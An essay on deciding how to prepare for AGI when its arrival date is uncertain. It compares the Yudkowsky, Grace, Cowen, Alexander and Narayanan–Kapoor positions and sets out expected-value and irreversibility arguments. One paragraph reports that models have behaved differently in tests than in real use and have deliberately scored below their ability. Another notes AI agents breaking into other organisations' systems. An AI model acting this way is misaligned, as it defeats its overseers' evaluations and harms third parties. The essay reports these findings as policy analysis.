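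His prediction about panic did worse. People in 2026 were reacting to documented failures of powerful systems rather than to something trivial or made up by a film studio. They were also reacting while AI was improving quickly. Nobody can tell yet whether AGI was close, so that part of his prediction can't be judged.

A fire alarm signals both that there is a fire and that people should leave now. In 2026 the evidence that AI systems could cause harm became much clearer, and companies acted on it, but that evidence gave little indication of when AGI would arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could support every one of the pauses. A society might therefore respond to AI's dangers fairly well without ever agreeing on how near AGI is. Yudkowsky largely ignores this possibility in his essay.

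One year is a weak test, and Grace's view is much harder to refute than Yudkowsky's. She was agnostic about whether an alarm would come, and her account of slowly rising concern fits both a fast response and a slow one. Yudkowsky made the riskier prediction, so he deserves more credit for the part that came true.

An event short of AGI would count against Yudkowsky if it led people who now disagree, such as Greg Brockman, LeCun and Marcus, to give similar dates and accept similar precautions. A binding agreement between the American and Chinese governments to limit training would count against him more, if they made it because both thought AGI was a few years away. A law passed after a disaster wouldn't be enough, since governments can respond to a disaster without having any opinion about AGI.

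Grace's view would be weaker if concern faded while the evidence of danger kept growing, for example if companies dropped their precautions after a few quiet months without hurting their reputations. Her view would also fail if opinions about AI hardened along party lines. She noticed that this happens with climate change, where people on one side gain approval by sounding worried and people on the other by sounding calm. If the same happened with AI, even a lot of new evidence would change few minds.

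## Why uncertainty can call for caution, and when it does not

People who can't tell whether AGI is five or fifty years away still have to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. Some treat the uncertainty as a reason to start early, and others as a reason to stop worrying. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander had a well-known argument about how to respond to uncertainty. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would be dangerous, but the same reasoning comes up in arguments about when AGI will arrive.

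### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody can foresee what a radical new technology will do. The essay first appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). When printing began, he wrote, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring. It made the scientific revolution possible, but it also helped cause the wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, in which we regard every specific scenario as fairly unlikely and human extinction as one distant possibility among many.

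Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground wasn't an option, because Americans' unusually long period of safety and slow technological change was about to end whatever they did about AI. He argued that going ahead would at least bring large benefits, including help with other threats to humanity, and that if America waited, China might take the lead. He still supported work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and had funded some of it.

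### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen was treating ignorance of the outcome as a reason to expect a good one. He added that people had reasoned the same way about AI timelines for years, but that when you have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

Alexander then looked for a better version of the argument and rejected three. One was that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so we should assume that AI doesn't either unless there is strong evidence that it does. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would not feel safe just because no starship had ever killed everyone. The low rate also depends on what one compares AI with. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming have failed to wipe out humanity. But by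 Alexander's count, one human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and each time the older species died out. Neither comparison fits AI very well. Anyone who prefers the comparison with inventions has to explain why, and uncertainty alone doesn't justify the choice.

Another version counts possible outcomes, which works only if they are all equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. By this reasoning, if AI could turn out in a hundred ways and only one of them is extinction, the chance of extinction is 1%. The aliens on the starship might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, but inventing more stories like these doesn't make the ship any safer.

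The last version treats anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Alexander compared it to doctors saying, in the early weeks of Covid, that there was no evidence the virus could pass between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

These replies answer Cowen's claim that extinction is too distant a possibility to impress anyone, but not his claim that staying on the ground is impossible. He bases that second claim on a comparison of the available choices and doesn't assume that everything will be fine. But even if rapid change is coming anyway, a country can still choose how fast to develop AI and what precautions to take. Cowen was also confident that the good would considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation was hopeless. Those are medium-term predictions about a radical technology, and he had just said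 that nobody is good at making such predictions.

### What Cowen gets right

Cowen's strongest point is that thinking about AI for a long time can create an "illusion of predictability". It is easier to describe how something gets destroyed than how millions of people will adapt, so the longer someone thinks about the future in the abstract, the more pessimistic they are likely to become. He was particularly suspicious of nine-part arguments built on new concepts. Even if each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all nine are right is only 0.8⁹, or 13%.

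That is a good reason to distrust any one detailed story of disaster. It is a weaker reason to think disaster unlikely, because many different stories can end in disaster. If twenty separate stories each have a 1% chance of coming true and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them does is 20%. Any one detailed story in which everything goes well deserves the same distrust.

The example of printing works best as a warning about policy. Someone in 1450 might have guessed that books would become cheap and that rulers would dislike some of them, but could hardly have known which restrictions on printers would prevent a religious war. The wrong restrictions might have held back science without preventing a war. So uncertainty about consequences is a reason to prefer precautions that would help in many futures.

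### Whether total ignorance means 50%

Alexander went too far in the other direction. He wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, using the meaningless question "are bloxors greeblic?" as his example. He argued that anyone who gives another figure has to make a specific case for it.

The rule breaks down when we apply it to dates. Someone who knows nothing about AGI could ask whether it will arrive before 2036, between 2036 and 2056, or after 2056 (or never). She is equally ignorant about all three, so the rule gives each 50%, for a total of 150%. If she instead gave each a third and then split the last period in two, each part would get a quarter, and AGI before 2036 would become less likely merely because she had redrawn her list. Alexander found this mistake in counting a hundred possible outcomes, but his own rule makes it too,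 with only two. It is an old problem with the general idea, which philosophers call the principle of indifference.

Total ignorance therefore doesn't imply any probability. But nobody is totally ignorant about AGI. People know roughly how long researchers have been trying and what AI systems can do, and can make a rough estimate from that, as Davidson did. Alexander didn't follow his own rule either. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, and said he got the figure by thinking about the question a lot.

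### A decision with numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can spend $1 billion on a ten-year programme of preparation. If AGI arrives during those ten years, it will cause a loss of $100 billion, of which the programme will avert a fifth, or $20 billion. If AGI doesn't arrive, the government has wasted its money and can decide again in ten years. The expected benefit is $20 billion times the chance of AGI within ten years, so the programme is worth its cost if that chance is above 5%.

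Suppose two officials both think there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within thirty years. One is confident that it will take about thirty years and gives only a 2% chance that it will arrive within ten. The other is very unsure when it will arrive and gives a 25% chance that it will be within ten. The table compares them with two officials who expect AGI much sooner.

| Forecast | Chance of AGI within ten years | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
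|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that AGI is far off | 2% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Unsure, with the same median date | 25% | 5 | 4 |
| Confident that AGI is near | 90% | 18 | 17 |
| Unsure, but thinks it is probably near | 60% | 12 | 11 |

An official who is confident that AGI is far off should wait, but one who has the same median date and is less sure of it should prepare. People who say that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution usually have this comparison in mind.

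But in the last two rows, uncertainty weakens the case for preparing. If the official who gives AGI a 90% chance lowers her estimate to 60%, the expected benefit falls from 18 to 12. This programme is still worth paying for, but one that cost 15 would have been worth it only before she lowered her estimate. In this example, uncertainty strengthens the case for preparing only when the alternative is being confident that AGI is far off. An activist who is sure that AGI will arrive next year can't appeal to uncertainty to support drastic measures, because a less certain forecast would weaken her case.

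The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this way of deciding in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They point out that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody can do either for AI. People's estimates of the risk from AI are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more, and a policy meant to reduce the danger might increase it.

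The example is as fragile as they suggest. If the programme averted one two-hundredth of the loss instead of a fifth, its expected benefit at a 25% chance would be 0.125, too little to justify its cost of 1. But the government still has to decide whether to fund the programme, even if it refuses to estimate the chance of AGI. If it accepts the other figures and does nothing, it is acting as if the chance of AGI within ten years were below 5%, and it would be better to say so and defend that figure. The calculation is useful for finding which assumption a disagreement depends on, but much less useful for settling it.

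### How long preparation takes

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has a well-known example about people who think a distant danger can wait. In the example, which TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends an automatic reply: "Humanity is currently out of office."

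The reply is absurd even though the aliens are decades away and have said so. When to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when they arrive. If humanity needs ten years to get ready, it can safely wait twenty before starting, but if it needs forty, it may already be too late. For AGI, both the preparation time and the arrival date are unknown. The example assumes that the aliens are certain to come and that humanity could do something useful about them, and people dispute both assumptions in the case of AGI.

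A long preparation time also changes the earlier calculation, which assumed that the ten-year programme gave some protection from the start. Suppose instead that the preparation takes ten years and is useless until it is finished. If AGI arrives within ten years, starting now won't help. Compared with starting in ten years, starting now makes a difference only if AGI arrives between ten and twenty years from now.

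The two officials with a median of thirty years now differ much less. If their probabilities follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the confident one gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving in that second decade, and the unsure one about 15%. Starting now therefore has an expected benefit of about 4 for the confident official and 3 for the unsure one, while waiting saves at most 1. Both should start, and the confident official has slightly more reason to. The official who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years gains at most 2 from this kind of preparation, because it will probably be too late, so she should look for something that works sooner.

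Someone who is sure that AGI is thirty years away can still have good reason to begin slow work now, such as training experts or negotiating a treaty. Waiting is safer for precautions that take only a few months to put in place, provided that people would get a few months' notice.

### Choices that nobody can undo

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a related problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a dam in a wild valley would be worth 10. Leaving the valley alone would be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances, and people will know which in ten years. Leaving it alone is worth 9 on average, slightly less than the dam. But if people wait, they can build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth 0 and keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 18, for an average of 14. Even if the delay reduces that by 2, waiting is better than building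 now, because nobody can restore the valley once it is under water.

Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) explain in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* that this value exists even for someone who doesn't dislike risk, and that anyone who ignores it will be too ready to take an irreversible step. They extended the idea to cases where doing nothing is irreversible. For example, if a town keeps polluting a lake until the fish die out, stopping later may not bring them back, but if it stops now and then learns that the lake could have absorbed the pollution, it can start again.

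People worried about AGI see it as a case of this kind. A government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't regain control of an AI system that has escaped for good, or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Precautions can also do irreversible harm, though. If a restriction delays a drug that AI would have helped discover, patients whom the drug would have cured may die before it arrives.

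Fisher and Hanemann also assumed that people learn about the lake at the same rate whatever they decide about pollution. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because researchers learn much about dangerous behaviour by building and testing systems. A complete halt would keep the most choices open, but it might slow the learning that makes it valuable to keep them open. Research on existing models could continue during a halt, so the amount of learning lost would depend on how closely future systems resemble present ones.

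### Objections to acting early

Safety work varies in how much it depends on the design of AGI, so the sceptics' common objection that it is wasted while nobody knows what AGI will look like is stronger against some work than others. In the example with a 25% chance of AGI, the programme had an expected benefit of 5, so it would still break even if it had only a one in five chance of suiting the eventual design. Research on the inner workings of one kind of model might have a lower chance than that, especially if Yann LeCun is right that language models are a dead end. Hiring people who understand AI into government, or improving a company's computer security, depends less on the design. Leo Szilard's secret patent was a small precaution of this kind, though it gave little protection once other physicists had published the key measurement.

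A more serious objection is that early restrictions can do harm and be hard to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so the thresholds may miss some of the systems they were meant to catch. EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises Cowen's broader complaint that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

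Legislators can reduce this danger by giving a rule an expiry date or requiring a review, though a regulator or a company the rule protects may still lobby to keep it. But waiting can also be hard to reverse. Once hospitals and banks depend on a few AI models, taking a faulty one out of service disrupts all those that use it. The objection is therefore a good reason to start with measures that restrict people very little, but not to do nothing.

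Some critics object to appeals to expected loss because a tiny chance of an enormous loss could justify almost anything. If the loss in the example were a billion instead of 100, a one in 200 million chance of AGI would justify the programme. The same reasoning could support building AGI as fast as possible, in case it prevents some other catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all future lives, and that calculations with infinite values tend to give absurd results.

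This is a good reason not to base the case for preparing on tiny probabilities, but most people who want to prepare don't base it on them. Many forecasters give AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving within fifteen years. People disagree much more about the chance that it would then be catastrophic, but Alexander, citing a survey led by Katja Grace, says the typical AI researcher puts existential risk from AI at 5 to 10%. People routinely insure themselves against smaller risks. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can reasonably reject the argument, but should explain why so many researchers are wrong.

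Finally, sceptics point out that earlier warnings were premature. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that now looks very weak, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Whether such a record should count against the people who give warnings depends on how confident they were. If they warn of ten unrelated events that each have a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none happens (0.9¹⁰). If they had given each event a 50% chance, the chance of ten misses would be only about one in a thousand, so nobody should trust their next warning much.

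False alarms do harm, because people respond less to each new one. But a lack of past disasters is weaker evidence about extinction than about ordinary accidents, since nobody would be left to record that a warning of extinction had come true. It makes more sense to judge people who warn of extinction by what they said about smaller failures. Some of those warnings came true in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

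### Policies for an unknown date

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may be stuck with measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. An earlier edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that waiting might even make it impossible to reduce the danger if AI's abilities suddenly jumped. The dilemma is hardest for people who expect a sudden advance, because gradual progress would let governments gather evidence and respond as they go.

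The report doesn't recommend a way out of the dilemma. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes rules that would make sense under several different futures. It notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios ranging from a plateau to accelerating progress and says present evidence can't rule any of them out. *Radical Optionality*, presented by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments should concentrate on keeping their options open. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will change the world within ten years as much as farming or industry did. It also assumes that nobody yet knows what the risks will be or how best to manage them, and that governments will have to oversee the technology in some way. Someone who accepts these assumptions would pay for inspectors and expertise now and leave most decisions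 about restrictions until later.

Companies have mostly preferred commitments that depend on measured capabilities. For example, a company promises that if a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several of these frameworks contain such if-then commitments. The commitments are attractive because nobody has to agree on a date, and the strictest precautions impose little burden until they are needed.

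This approach assumes that tests will detect a dangerous ability before it does harm, and early enough for the company to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several reasons for doubt. Tests before release often fail to predict what a model does in real use, and some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. In experiments, models have also scored below their real ability. A company could allow for this by setting its thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, but it would then take on the burden of its precautions sooner. Most of the commitments are also voluntary, so a company under pressure from its rivals may abandon them.

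Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what they call resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did, with people keeping control of important decisions. On that assumption, institutions will have time to learn from failures that they can survive. Many of the measures they recommend would be useful even if they are wrong about this:

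- protecting the free press and fair labour markets, which other shocks threaten too
- paying for research on AI's risks and hiring technical experts in government
- setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report accidents, and protecting employees who expose dangers

They call these "no regret" policies. Other measures, such as encouraging competition and the release of models that anyone can download, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

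In 2026 they defended resilience again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering a writer who thought AI's emergent abilities made it fundamentally different from earlier technologies and justified restrictions on what companies can release. Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with them, quotes their three objections to such restrictions: they tend to respond to expected harms instead of actual ones, they limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and they bypass the normal processes of government. The objection about expected harms is convincing if the first serious harm will be limited, but it has no force against a danger that might leave nobody to learn from it.

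Yudkowsky and Soares think AGI is a danger of that kind, and they call for an international agreement to enforce a worldwide halt to developing more powerful AI. Their view depends much less on when AGI will arrive than on the belief that superhuman AI, if anyone built it with present methods, would almost certainly kill everyone. They also think no test or warning can reliably show when the next step would be fatal. Anyone who believed both would want to stop well before that step, even if it were probably decades away. Someone who puts the danger at 5% could still favour a halt, but would have to weigh it against the benefits AI would bring in the meantime.

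A halt also has to be enforceable. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would be, because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. They add that concentrating AI in a few hands creates its own dangers. If many services rely on the same model, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. Defenders of a halt could reply that the most advanced models still need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but this would change if somebody found the method that Steven Byrnes expects, which would need much less computing power.

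These disagreements make compromise difficult on some measures. For example, openly releasing powerful models spreads the means of defence if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but the danger if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers would help in either case, so a government could begin both without deciding who is right or predicting when AGI will come.
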